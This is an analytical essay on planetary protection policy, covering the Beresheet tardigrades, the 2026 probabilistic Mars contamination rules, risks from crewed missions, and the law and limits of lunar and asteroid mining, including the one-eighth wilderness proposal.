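| Undeclared cargo | The foundation did not report the tardigrades | Applicants describe the spacecraft's composition, with no question about organisms | Applicants assess their own missions |
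| No effective inspection | The FAA planned to monitor Beresheet's contamination controls, but nobody found the tardigrades | Mainly company statements and limited reporting | Experts review the company's plan |
| No penalty | No known sanction followed | The office can revoke a voluntary certificate, and other regulators may take action | The regulator can refuse a licence |

### Whether companies should have a binding duty

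Companies have good reason to complain about the present arrangement. Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2019) consulted more than 50 people in government, industry and research for *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy*, a study commissioned by the White House science office. They found that nobody could tell a company what process to follow to get planetary protection approval. Some companies believed that NASA's policy did not and should not apply to them.

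Uncertainty about requirements is expensive for a start-up, because a late request can delay a launch or force changes to finished hardware. SpaceX received NASA's questions roughly two months before the Falcon Heavy flew. NASA could not have asked much earlier, since it did not know about the car, but a company with a clear list of requirements would have known from the beginning what to submit.

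The direct cost is harder to judge. Locke and colleagues heard estimates of 3% to 14% of the budget for Mars missions, while one company put its own possible cost at 40%. They concluded that the true figure might be unknowable, because engineers do so much of the work as part of ordinary design. The 40% estimate came from a single interviewee with an interest in looser rules. But a small private mission could plausibly pay a larger share than a billion-dollar NASA project, since some of the work costs about the same whatever the budget.

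The industry does not reject planetary protection outright. In *CSF Applauds NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board Report*, the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, recognised its "important principles" while supporting simpler rules that would make it easier for private companies to take part. The Space Review opposed a heavy response to Beresheet, warning that new rules with fees for decontamination and review could add millions of dollars to a mission. It preferred clearer disclosure requirements and some way to deter individuals from concealing things.

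The argument for a binding duty is that voluntary compliance fails with the operators most likely to cause trouble. The Space Review's essays base a version of this argument on trust. Regulators can ask few questions only if applicants answer honestly, and one operator's concealment may bring stricter rules for everyone else. Other countries may also feel less bound by COSPAR's policy if the United States lets its companies ignore it. This effect is speculative, but the United States has relied on other countries following its example in space, where there are few binding rules.

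Matching the requirements to the destination would answer much of the objection about cost. The National Academies found that the vast majority of private missions, planned or under way, needed little more than documents and an inventory of organic materials to meet planetary protection requirements. A law could require those documents for flights to the Moon at little expense and reserve costly cleaning for the few companies that want to land on Mars. Companies would probably object much more to the cleaning requirement.

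Locke and colleagues considered three forms a binding duty could take. Companies could follow NASA's goals and procedures, NASA's goals with their own procedures, or different goals based directly on the Outer Space Treaty. Identical rules would treat the risk equally but might stop some private missions or tempt companies to cut corners. Letting companies devise their own procedures would allow cheaper methods, but a regulator might lack the expertise to judge them. Different goals would leave more room for commercial projects, but they would increase the risk to science and hold government missions to a higher standard than private ones.

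For the Moon, the second option seems the most sensible, because an honest inventory does not depend on how a company builds its spacecraft. However, a duty that applied only to the company with the launch licence would have missed the Arch Mission Foundation. To prevent another Beresheet, Congress would have to require every cargo supplier to declare what it puts aboard.

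## The 2026 rewrite of the Mars rules

Most private missions need little more than paperwork, but a company that wants to land on Mars must meet the spore limits. On 29 September 2026, COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection endorsed a second way to comply, in which a mission team calculates the chance that the mission will contaminate Mars. The text of a directive from NASA administrator Jared Isaacman became public the same day. Both the panel's method and the directive limit that chance to 1 in 10,000 per mission. COSPAR would keep the spore limits as an alternative, but Isaacman wants NASA to move away from them for most missions.

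### From the 2019 review to the directive

In 2019 an independent board reviewed planetary protection for NASA and found that the FAA would readily have approved the Beresheet tardigrades. In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a committee compared the board's report with the Academies' own 2018 study and found that they mostly agreed. Both reports recommended a policy for human missions, and both recommended that NASA set requirements without prescribing how engineers meet them.

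The board considered COSPAR's guidelines only one way of complying with Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, and recommended that the United States work through a United Nations committee instead. The National Academies objected that the board gave no analysis to support this, and the UN committee had named COSPAR as the appropriate authority in 2017.

NASA issued an interim directive on crewed Mars missions in 2020. According to NASA's *Architecture-Driven Planetary Protection Considerations* (2025), it called for ways to monitor the microbes that travel with astronauts, technology to limit their release, and research on how Mars would spread or kill them. NASA had cancelled the directive by January 2026, according to slides that Benardini and colleagues showed to COSPAR's Panel. The slides also give 24 September 2026 as the expiry date of NASA's procedural requirements for robotic missions,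 and NASA does not seem to have announced a replacement or an extension. The spore limits probably did not lapse with the procedures, because they are in NASA's technical standard on cleanliness, a separate document with no listed expiry date.

At the same meeting, Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, explained why NASA wanted a change. They considered the existing limits inadequate for robotic spacecraft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface, for crews, and for missions that use Martian resources. The total contamination allowed on a spacecraft's surface does not increase with its size, so large landers have to be cleaner per square metre than small ones.

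In late August NASA invited outside experts to join a team called M-FORCE. According to the call, reproduced in *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026), the team would use more than 60 years of data about the Martian atmosphere and surface to reassess the chances that microbes would escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow. NASA gave the team three months and promised to publish its report. This is a much smaller undertaking than the permanent, independent advisory body that the National Academies recommended after the 2019 review.

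Isaacman issued a directive without waiting for the team. The directive, which Cowing published in full, tells NASA to return "immediately" to a limit of 1 in 10,000 while it reassesses its requirements for every body it explores. The planetary protection officer must deliver recommendations by December 2026. NASA will engage with COSPAR "as appropriate", without committing to COSPAR's timetable.

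M-FORCE met in Cleveland in October. Its eight outside members include microbiologists, a planetary scientist and a law professor, according to *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026). NASA said the team would send its findings to Isaacman within weeks and release them once approved. By early December, neither those findings nor the officer's recommendations appeared to have been published. COSPAR's Bureau does not seem to have announced a decision on the Mars update either, although it approved the previous revision about a month after the Panel did.

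### The probability inside the spore limit

The spore limits also come from a probability, so in one respect the change is smaller than it looks. COSPAR explains that the limits evolved from attempts to keep the chance of growth on Mars to 1 in 10,000. In effect, they are the output of an old model, which mission teams can use without running the model themselves.

A simplified calculation shows how letting teams estimate the risk themselves could raise the number of spores they may launch. For 500,000 spores to carry a combined risk of no more than 1 in 10,000, each can have on average at most a 1 in 5 billion chance of starting a population. If a team uses its own model and estimates that chance at 1 in 500 billion, it could launch 50 million spores, a hundred times as many, and still meet the same limit.

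A fixed limit cannot take account of a safer landing site or a better understanding of what kills microbes. The European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Modernizing planetary protection toolkits* (2025) calls standards based on the Viking missions outdated, so Isaacman's NASA is not alone in its dissatisfaction with them. New data also keep arriving. In November, Cowing's *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (2026) reported a finding that spores spreading from a lander are unlikely to contaminate the samples of later life-detection missions. A model can include this result as a lower chance of transport, but a spore limit cannot.

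A model is only as good as its assumptions, as a proposal from Pioneer Labs illustrates. This organisation engineers microbes that could make useful materials on Mars, and its co-founder Una Nattermann is a member of M-FORCE. Pedersen, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms*, consider a tank that leaks a trillion living bacteria onto the surface. They assume that every cell escapes, which leaves a simple formula:

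chance of contamination = number of cells × chance that a cell can grow

To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each cell's chance of growing must be no more than 1 in 10 million billion. No laboratory can test that many cells at once, so the team ran two experiments and multiplied the results. In one, it starved a strain of carbon for 69 days. In the other, it kept the same strain very short of water for 56 days. Nothing grew in either test. From the number of cells tested, the team calculated that the chance of growth was at most about 1.2 in 100 billion under starvation and 1.5 in 10 trillion under dryness. The product of these limits would permit a spill of 56 billion billion cells.

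The product is valid only if the two stresses act independently, a condition that also concerned the National Research Council in its study of icy moons. Pedersen and colleagues argue that their margin is large enough to absorb some interaction, but they leave out the possibility that Mars has extremely thin films of nearly pure water. A cell in such a film would have enough water, so only the starvation result would count. The permitted spill would then be about 8 million cells, far below the trillion in their scenario. The true chance of growth may be much lower than the experiments could show, but the assumption about films changes the permitted number by a factor of almost 7 trillion.

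In *Rethinking planetary protection*, Daniel Brener and Charles Cockell propose estimating how long a microbial population would last, given its rates of growth and death, instead of asking whether it can grow at all. This would distinguish a colony that disappears within weeks from one that is still there when the next life-detection mission arrives.

### Who builds the model and who can check it

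A spore count has blind spots, but a second laboratory can repeat it on the same spacecraft before launch. Under COSPAR's proposed alternative, Cowing reported, each mission would model its own contamination pathways and controls. Isaacman's directive lists similar inputs, including how microbes leave the spacecraft, where they travel, what they survive and how reliable the spacecraft is. A reviewer can check the mathematics but may be unable to check the values independently, especially if a company treats its reliability data as confidential. In 2018, NASA tried to calculate the chance that Elon Musk's car would hit Mars, but could not do so with the trajectory data SpaceX had supplied.

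Mars orbiters have long been allowed to meet either a probability limit or a spore limit, and the probabilistic route can work well. The United Arab Emirates chose it for its Hope orbiter because managers thought that controlling bioburden posed a greater risk to the spacecraft's development. *The Emirates Mars Mission* explains that the team assumed the spacecraft would fail at each critical point, so it did not have to estimate the spacecraft's reliability. Engineers also shielded the pressure vessels from micrometeorites. The team consulted COSPAR and several space agencies from 2015 onwards.

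That example is encouraging, but scientists understand orbital mechanics far better than they understand how microbes behave in Martian soil. A team can also assume the worst about an engine and still fly the mission, whereas no lander could meet the rules if the team assumed that every microbe could grow.

NASA's MAVEN orbiter relied on cleanliness instead. Benardini and colleagues reported in January that NASA had lost contact with it on 6 December. Losing control of the spacecraft does not undo the cleaning, but relying on trajectory requires engineers to have correctly estimated the chance of such a failure.

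COSPAR's Panel reviews individual missions only when a state asks. Writing about Isaacman's directive, Blizovsky asks how anyone would validate the models, since a model's usefulness depends on its assumptions and on how scientists check them. M-FORCE could partly address this by publishing standard values for survival, transport and growth, with a range for each. Mission teams would supply the facts about their own hardware and justify any departure from the published values. NASA has promised to release the team's parameters and reasoning, which makes such a system possible, but it has not committed to one.

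### What "reduce this threshold" could mean

Isaacman writes that NASA's "objective is to further reduce this threshold". The threshold is a maximum probability, so reducing it should mean a stricter rule, such as 1 in 100,000. But the rest of the directive suggests a looser one. In it, Isaacman complains of "procedure-heavy" rules, attributes the existing figure to old sterilization technology, and aims to let NASA explore faster. A reader could reasonably take "reduce" to mean reducing the burden on missions.

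If NASA made the limit ten times stricter but also adopted estimates of microbial survival that were a thousand times lower, a spacecraft could carry a hundred times as many microbes as before. The effect of a new limit is therefore hard to judge until NASA publishes the assumptions that go with it.

The directive also misleadingly describes its limit as a "return to the original." In 1964 COSPAR wanted less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a lander carried even one living organism. Isaacman's limit applies to the chance that organisms reach a place where they survive and multiply. An ordinary Mars lander carrying 300,000 spores could meet Isaacman's limit, even though it would almost certainly fail the 1964 one.

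### A thousand missions at the limit

Both versions of the new rule apply to one mission at a time, but the risk to Mars accumulates across missions. If *N* independent missions each have probability *p* of contaminating the planet, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. COSPAR's general guideline for the total chance of contaminating a planetary body is 1 in 1,000.

| Missions | Total risk at 1 in 10,000 each | Limit per mission needed to keep the total near 1 in 1,000 | Total risk if the true figure is 1 in 1,000 each |
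|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 1 million | 63% |

Ten missions at the limit use up the whole allowance. This was not an immediate concern when a few agencies sent a spacecraft every couple of years, but a company that wants to settle Mars would need fleets. The totals are upper limits, since many missions would fall well below 1 in 10,000 and orbiters that never touch the planet add little. The last column shows the more worrying case, where every team uses the same optimistic estimate and the true risk is ten times higher.

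Nobody is responsible for adding up these risks or dividing the allowance. If COSPAR enforced its general guideline, the first ten operators could use the whole allowance and leave nothing for a country that arrived later. If the new Mars limit replaces the guideline, each mission can comply while the combined risk keeps growing. Either a shared budget or a limit that tightens as traffic increases would solve the problem, but the announcements of 29 September mention neither.

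### When the fifty years end

The total also depends on how long the protection lasts. COSPAR counts 50 years from each spacecraft's launch, although elsewhere in its 2026 policy it counts at least 50 years from arrival. The difference is less than a year for a typical trip to Mars. Isaacman disagrees more fundamentally, describing NASA in his directive as working at "the close of the original 50-year" period and treating the count from launch as a later extension, one of several increasingly conservative measures.

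The directive gives no starting date. Fifty years before 2026 is 1976, when the Viking landers arrived, but COSPAR had introduced the period in the 1960s. According to Isaacman, scientists expected astronauts to follow the first robots soon and settle the question of life on Mars, and the restriction was meant to last until then. If every launch restarts the period, the temporary restriction will last as long as anyone keeps exploring.

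This is a reasonable complaint about the form of the rule, but it does not establish that the period has served its purpose, which was to keep Mars clean while scientists searched it for life. That search has barely begun, as no lander since Viking has carried life-detection instruments. It has fallen behind schedule along with human exploration, so a deadline based on the expected pace of both is no longer justified.

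COSPAR's proposed alternative applies its limit over the 50-year period. Isaacman's directive sets a limit "per mission" but no time period, so NASA will have to decide whether its models should cover ten years, fifty or more. If the period of protection really were over, the calculation would have no obvious end point.

Protection could instead end when scientists have completed an agreed set of searches. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (2026) says the main long-term task of planetary protection will be to determine when the surface has been "sufficiently searched", even though the paper considers deliberately releasing microbes there. An international working group is already drawing up part of such a list. According to *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope* (Cowing, 2026), its task is to rank the investigations that robots should carry out before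 people arrive, including those that human activity might spoil. A list would tie the restriction to its purpose better than a date does. However, scientists who want more time would have a reason to keep adding to it, and governments would still have to agree on who declares the search complete.

### Crews that cannot be sealed in

The directive cites human exploration as a main reason for changing the rules, but M-FORCE covers orbiters and ordinary robotic landers. The interim directive on crews has been cancelled, so NASA has no public requirements for the crewed missions that prompted much of the revision.

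A spore limit does not work for crews because people keep producing microbes. Engineers can measure the spores on a robot before launch and treat the result as fixed, but NASA describes people on the surface as "a continuous contamination source". Current spacesuits are pressurized and allow small leaks, and habitats and airlocks will also leak or vent. Apollo astronauts left their waste on the Moon, where microbes were unlikely to survive, but a Mars crew may have to contain its waste, destroy it or bring it home.

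Calculation does not easily solve this either. The method Pedersen and colleagues propose works for a known strain grown in quantity or for a defined community, but a human gut contains a large and varied population, some of which nobody can grow in a laboratory. If a crew released a billion microbes over its stay, the average chance of growth would have to be below 1 in 10 trillion, and researchers could not test all the species.

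Advocates of human access argue that exploration is the reason for going to Mars and that people can do much more of it than robots. They regard a rule that no crew can satisfy as, in effect, a ban on crews. Since planetary protection exists to serve the search for life, they see little sense in excluding the most capable searchers. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* adds that microbes that escape from habitats are not expected to grow without shelter.

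COSPAR replies that planetary protection goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission", and that a crew's abilities help astrobiology only if its contamination is controlled and understood. A microbe found outside a leaking habitat, for example, may have come from the crew. But COSPAR accepts that crews cannot work entirely inside closed systems and that the detailed guidelines for crews may differ from those for robots. The two sides therefore agree more on methods than on what should happen if no method is good enough.

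Zones offer the most plausible compromise. NASA suggests keeping crews away from regions more likely to hold evidence of life and sending clean robots there instead. Both the 2019 board and the National Academies wanted research on "exploration zones", which would depend on how far wind can carry living microbes from a base. The November finding about spores is encouraging, but it concerns contamination from a landed spacecraft, and a base would release microbes for months or years. Until there is better evidence, there is a strong case for sending robots to the most promising sites first, because that will no longer be possible once people arrive.

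Under Isaacman's exception, missions that actively search for life in target regions will keep their existing requirements, which protect their samples from microbes carried by their own spacecraft. The exception does not replace zoning, because these requirements do nothing about microbes from an earlier lander or a nearby crew.

### What compliance costs

Cost is a weaker reason for abandoning the spore limits than critics suggest. Silvio Sinibaldi, ESA's planetary protection officer, and his colleague Albert Haldemann reviewed the agency's missions by interviewing project teams and studying their records. *Testing the hypothesis* (Sinibaldi, 2026) puts the cost of planetary protection at up to about 5% of the total for Mars landers and well below 1% for JUICE, the orbiter bound for Jupiter's moons. For JUICE, developing and validating the computational tools took about eight months of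 one person's work, and the spacecraft needed most of the protective design anyway to survive Jupiter's radiation.

More than half of the planetary protection cost for landers came from facilities and new methods, which later missions can often reuse. Beagle 2, a small lander launched in 2003, may have spent 10% to 15% of its budget on planetary protection because it needed Europe's first very clean assembly facility for a Mars lander. ESA later decommissioned that cleanroom because it was too small for the ExoMars rover. The rover project needed about nine engineers and five technicians, who took more than 12,000 samples from the rover and the module that carries it.

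Sinibaldi runs the programme whose cost he is defending, and ESA's contracts prevented him from publishing absolute figures. The cost of protecting Mars is also hard to separate from the cost of keeping instruments clean enough to work. Still, the estimate comes from project records, and it fits better with the 3% to 14% that Locke and colleagues heard in the United States than with claims that protection doubles a mission's price. Beagle 2 suggests that newcomers may pay a larger share, which matters for private companies.

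Sinibaldi expects modelling to require new ESA investment in DNA-based tests and risk assessment, and hopes that this investment will keep costs for landers at or below 5%. The better argument for the change is that fixed limits do not work for very large spacecraft or crews, which ESA has never tried to land on Mars.

### Where SpaceX stands

SpaceX's Starship is the private vehicle most likely to test the new rules. It is about 50 metres tall and 9 metres wide, so its sides alone have an area of roughly 1,400 square metres. Interior surfaces that gas can reach also count, so Starship would exceed the size at which NASA considers the present limits inadequate.

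Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, the day before the directive became public. It released a group of satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety reasons (AP, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). Musk had unveiled his plans for the rocket ten years earlier, and in October Jones (2026) noted in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that it still had "major capabilities to demonstrate" before it could carry out full missions to the Moon or Mars.

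In early December Musk predicted that an uncrewed Starship would land on Mars in five to six years, around 2032. According to IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026), he said SpaceX must show that the landing system is reliable before it carries people. He hopes to reach the Moon in 2028, with people possibly following before the end of that year. These are an owner's forecasts for an unfinished vehicle, but on this schedule regulators would have several years to decide what the operator of a private lander must prove.

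An uncrewed test flight could still contaminate Mars, and an unreliable landing system makes a crash more likely. NASA can write its requirements into the contract if it pays for the flight, but if SpaceX pays, neither Isaacman's directive nor COSPAR's update will bind the company directly. The FAA would have to decide during its payload review whether to ask for a spore count, a model or neither.

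## Mining the Moon and asteroids, and the one-eighth proposal

Planetary protection leaves most of the bodies that miners might want open to anyone who can reach them. A company that wants to mine an asteroid may only have to file some documents, while one that wants to land on Mars has to count spores or model contamination. Other law governs whether a miner may keep what it digs up, and that law is unsettled.

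### What planetary protection asks of miners

COSPAR's least restrictive category, Category I, includes asteroids that heat has altered but not melted into a core and crust. Carbonaceous asteroids, which are rich in organic compounds, fall into Category II, so operators must also list the organic materials aboard their spacecraft. COSPAR considers stricter controls on small bodies unwarranted, except in individual cases.

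Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, is an exception. It counts as an Icy World, so a mining lander would start in Category IV. Bringing ore to Earth can also be harder than mining it, because COSPAR's six questions about returned samples apply to carbonaceous asteroids.

On the Moon, documentation requirements depend on where a spacecraft goes. An orbiter needs only basic documentation. A lander that stays away from the poles must also list its volatile organic materials, leftover propellant and exhaust products. Operators of landers that enter a permanently shadowed region or go south of 79°S or north of 86°N must provide the fullest list, which covers every organic material aboard that exceeds 1 kg in total, including material in secondary payloads.

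Some shadowed craters on the Moon are cold enough to have kept ice for billions of years. Scientists want to study it as a record of how water and organic compounds arrived there, while companies want it for drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel. COSPAR's inventory of organic materials helps later researchers recognise material from Earth, but it does not limit how much ice anyone removes. A company that listed its materials could dig out all the ice in a crater and still comply.

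### Who owns extracted material

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. No country can therefore claim a lunar crater. The treaty does not specify whether someone who removes a tonne of ice from the crater owns the ice.

Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) argues for ownership. The group, which promotes private settlement of space, says that government budgets cannot sustain a human presence there and that investors need certainty about what they will own. It also notes that the Moon Agreement, a later treaty, bans appropriation only of resources "in place". This wording is evidence that negotiators distinguished between ice in the ground and ice that has been extracted, but most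 spacefaring states never accepted the agreement.

The opposing argument relies on the words "by means of use". A company that removes everything valuable from a site excludes others as effectively as an owner would, even if it never claims the ground.

Small asteroids make the distinction harder to apply. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* discusses a 2023 NASA contract with the company TransAstra for an inflatable device that could "envelop a noncooperative object". It compares this to the right of capture, a legal rule that lets a person gain ownership of a natural resource by taking it. If a company captured a whole asteroid, nothing would remain in place, and the company would have taken a celestial body as well as its resources.

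The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle the terms of access before anyone had mining interests to protect. It declared the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", and it also covers other bodies in the Solar System. The parties promised to set up an international regime to govern mining once it was about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably.

Fewer than 20 states are parties to the Moon Agreement. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn. American space advocates campaigned against ratification because they believed common ownership would discourage private investment. Joining also meant committing to a regime whose terms nobody had written. Countries with space programmes risked losing freedom of action, and other countries could expect no revenue for decades.

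A US act of 2015 entitles American citizens to possess, own, transport, use and sell the space resources they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations. The act also disclaims sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed laws that also recognise ownership of extracted material. Russia has objected that such laws conflict with the ban on appropriation, and Pavlova and Klyuchnikova examine this conflict in *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*.

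The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles, in 2020. Like the national laws, the accords hold that extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation. Signatories may declare temporary safety zones around their operations, and they agree to preserve historic sites such as the Apollo landing places. By late April 2026, 63 countries had signed, according to NASA's *Principles for a Safe, Peaceful, and Prosperous Future in Space* (2026). Russia and China have not signed.

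The accords cannot amend the treaty, but when a treaty is ambiguous, what its parties do and say about it can affect its accepted meaning. Each new signature therefore makes the American interpretation harder to reverse. Supporters of common ownership have no comparable coalition of countries with the means to mine.

### What the United Nations draft would protect

A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space plans to finish a set of recommended principles for space resource activities in 2027, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The committee would have to approve them by consensus, and the General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution.

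According to the transcript of an April 2026 meeting (United Nations, *Outer Space*), the group's chair, Steven Freeland, promised a consolidated draft by early September and announced up to six more meetings. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) gives 24 September as the date of the first of these meetings.

The July 2025 *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, prepared by Freeland as chair and Ahmed as vice-chair, separates points of broad agreement from disputed ones. The agreed points reserve no areas, but they ask states to preserve the space environment for future generations and, as far as practicable, to restore mined areas to their original condition. Nobody could restore ancient ice after turning it into fuel, so the words "as far as practicable" would excuse a great deal of damage.

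The agreed part also requires miners to preserve free access to all areas of the Moon and other bodies. Space Daily noted that an earlier draft did not resolve the tension between access and protection. A reserve that bans extraction but admits visitors is compatible with free access, though one that also kept visitors out would be much harder to reconcile with it.

The protective proposals are all in the disputed part. One would protect areas of special scientific, environmental, historical or cultural interest. A second would have states avoid depleting an area's resources or destroying a celestial body, which could rule out using up a small asteroid. A third would let later revisions consider "international preserves", an idea already in the Moon Agreement.

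The disputed part also contained the statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Space Renaissance International reported that the group provisionally added such language to the main text at a meeting in September 2025. In October, the clauses on special areas and depletion still lacked common support. Outside groups have continued to press for reserves. One example is the Moon Village Association's *COPUOS 68th Session CRP* (2025), a paper on designating sites of special scientific interest on the Moon.

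Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), in *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, describe the draft as a compromise that may win wide support without resolving the main disagreements, including those over private ownership, extraction quotas and benefit sharing. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) told the committee in July that only a few countries can extract space resources and that the benefits should reach all humankind. Because the committee works by consensus, a single state can block either a reserve or a clear right to mine. Even an agreed text would not be legally binding.

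### Three doublings from exhaustion

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019), an astrophysicist and a philosopher, propose a much larger restriction. They argue that humanity should use at most one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. The other seven-eighths would remain wilderness, meaning places people may visit and study but not use as a regular source of materials.

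Their reason is the speed of exponential growth. If use grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles about every 20 years:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.035 ≈ 20 years

Once growth has continued for long enough, the total amount used since mining began also doubles about every 20 years, so about as much is used in each doubling period as in all the earlier ones combined. When one-eighth of a resource has been used, a quarter will be gone in 20 years, half in 40 and all of it in 60.

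Elvis and Milligan want the limit to act as a tripwire that leaves time to move to an economy that needs no new materials. They accept that reasonable people might choose another fraction, but think the warning should come at least two doublings before exhaustion. A much earlier tripwire would depend on longer forecasts, which magnify small errors in the growth rate, and people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm. They want governments to adopt the principle centuries early because restrictions are easier to agree on before competing interests form.

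### Checking the 400 years

Elvis and Milligan estimate that space mining would reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years. They assume that the asteroid belt, like the Earth as a whole, is about 30% iron, which gives it about a billion billion tonnes of iron. (They put the belt's mass at 0.5% of the Earth's. It should be 0.05%, but the tonnage they use is correct.) One-eighth of that iron is about 1.5 million times the 82 billion tonnes in the Earth's known iron reserves. Growing by a factor of a million takes roughly 20 doublings, or 400 years at 20 years per doubling.

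Adding up each year's use gives almost the same answer. Starting from 2.2 billion tonnes a year, the world's iron ore output in 2016, total use reaches one-eighth of the belt's iron after about 420 years. If miners leave out the four largest asteroids, which hold around 60% of the metal, it takes about 395 years. One-eighth of the remaining iron is about 600,000 times the Earth's reserves, less than the million given in the paper.

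The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that space mining begins at Earth's current output, and nobody mines iron in space yet. The table shows how the date changes with the starting output and the growth rate.

| Iron mined in the first year | Annual growth | Time until one-eighth is used | Time from there to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 billion tonnes | 2% | 700 years | 105 years |
| 2.2 billion tonnes | 3.5% | 420 years | 60 years |
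| 2.2 billion tonnes | 10% | 160 years | 22 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 3.5% | 850 years | 60 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 10% | 320 years | 22 years |

An industry that starts small could therefore take twice as long to reach the limit. Faster growth, such as growth driven by AI, would bring that date forward and leave less time to change the economy. At 10% a year, that time would shrink from 60 years to 22.

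Expanding into new territory would add little time before resources run out. The Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but if use grew 3.5% a year, it would last about another 60 years. The much more distant Oort cloud of comets would add about 80 years.

### What the limit depends on

Steady growth over four centuries is the least certain premise. Elvis and Milligan base it on iron production, which rose about a thousandfold between 1800 and 1994. They acknowledge that growth usually slows, as China's did after 2015, but see no guarantee that it will slow in time. But by the end of the 420 years, miners would be extracting more than 4 quadrillion tonnes a year, or about 430,000 tonnes per person for a population of ten billion, compared with less than a third of a tonne today. The forecast makes sense only if the population grows enormously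 or people find vast new uses for iron.

This does not defeat the proposal, because the limit requires no sacrifice if growth stops before reaching it. But it also means the limit would do little for centuries. Miners could exhaust the ice in the Moon's most useful craters while overall use stayed far below one-eighth. Elvis and Milligan allow for stronger protection of particular places, which would need separate rules.

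The one-eighth limit also depends on a reliable estimate of the total. Known reserves on Earth include only ore worth extracting, whereas the estimate for the belt includes all its iron, some of it in ordinary rock. Elvis and Milligan reply that collisions broke up many of the original bodies and exposed their metal cores. Even so, nobody knows how much of the metal is practical to mine. If only an eighth of the estimated amount were usable, miners would reach the limit just as the supply ran out. A full survey would help, but at the current rate of about 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of the nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years.

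It is not obvious what quantity the one-eighth limit should apply to. Elvis and Milligan suggest surface area for planets and large moons, and mass for most asteroids. The choice matters a great deal on the Moon, where stripping the top three metres from the entire surface would disturb all of its area but only about 1 part in 200,000 of its volume. A company that wanted material near the surface would prefer a limit based on mass.

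Elvis and Milligan propose dividing the Solar System into sectors and limiting use in each to one-eighth by default. Heavy use in one sector would require restraint in another, and regulators could discourage mining on Ceres by counting each tonne from there twice. Someone would still have to decide how to compare different resources, such as square kilometres of Mars and tonnes of asteroid. Elvis and Milligan expect arguments over this and acknowledge the abuses in carbon trading, but they think an imperfect system could still prevent a crisis.

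Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. Elvis and Milligan doubt that any central authority could control the whole Solar System, so they favour negotiation among many parties. Negotiation might settle which asteroids to mine first, but a cap on total use works only if someone tracks the total and can refuse the next mine, even when seven-eighths of the material remains and the mine's owner can object that others were allowed to open earlier. One member of the UN working group has proposed an international body to ensure compliance with the law on space resources. Space Renaissance International supports avoiding depletion but opposes giving a supranational authority power over mining, and considers consultation enough.

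COSPAR's guideline for the total risk of contaminating a planet has the same weakness as the one-eighth principle, because nobody divides the allowance among missions. The one-eighth principle would also be harder to follow than a class ban, since a miner can tell whether an asteroid is in a banned class but can't know whether it is in the permitted eighth until somebody has chosen that eighth.

### Wilderness or construction site

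Elvis and Milligan want to leave most of the Solar System alone for the sake of future people. Other wilderness advocates think planets deserve protection for their own sake. In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, Likavčan (2025) groups several of these views as a "conservationist" approach and proposes a "constructivist" alternative.

The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, one of the conservationists Likavčan discusses, would forbid physical or biological harm to any planetary body. He regards each one as a unique product of nature and argues that people know too little to improve on it. Irreversible changes would also deprive scientists of what they could have learned by observing. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have a more modest plan for parks on Mars, where visitors would follow set routes, wear suits with sterilized exteriors and leave no waste behind. Their reasons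 include beauty and education as well as science.

Likavčan objects that this approach treats planets as isolated, when they have always exchanged material. Martian rocks land on Earth, and samples from the asteroid Bennu contained 14 of the 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses. On this view, the Solar System has been producing planets and life for billions of years, and human activity continues the process. Likavčan adds that contamination will become harder to define as scientists widen their definitions of life.

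The natural exchange of material between planets is good evidence that they are not sealed off from one another, but it is a much weaker justification for what people do on them. Asteroid impacts have caused extinctions on Earth, but that does not make it acceptable for people to cause extinctions. Human activity can also move material faster than natural exchange does and can target the few places that matter most. COSPAR can limit the spread of Earth microbes without a general definition of life.

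Likavčan supports strict containment for Martian samples and says mission planners should weigh the risks and benefits of each interaction instead of following absolute rules. He also argues that conservation is a form of construction, since people design nature reserves and maintain them through law and enforcement. A reserve covering seven-eighths of the Solar System would fit that description. The constructivist approach therefore does not rule out the one-eighth principle, which allows trade-offs between places and does not claim that asteroids have value in themselves.

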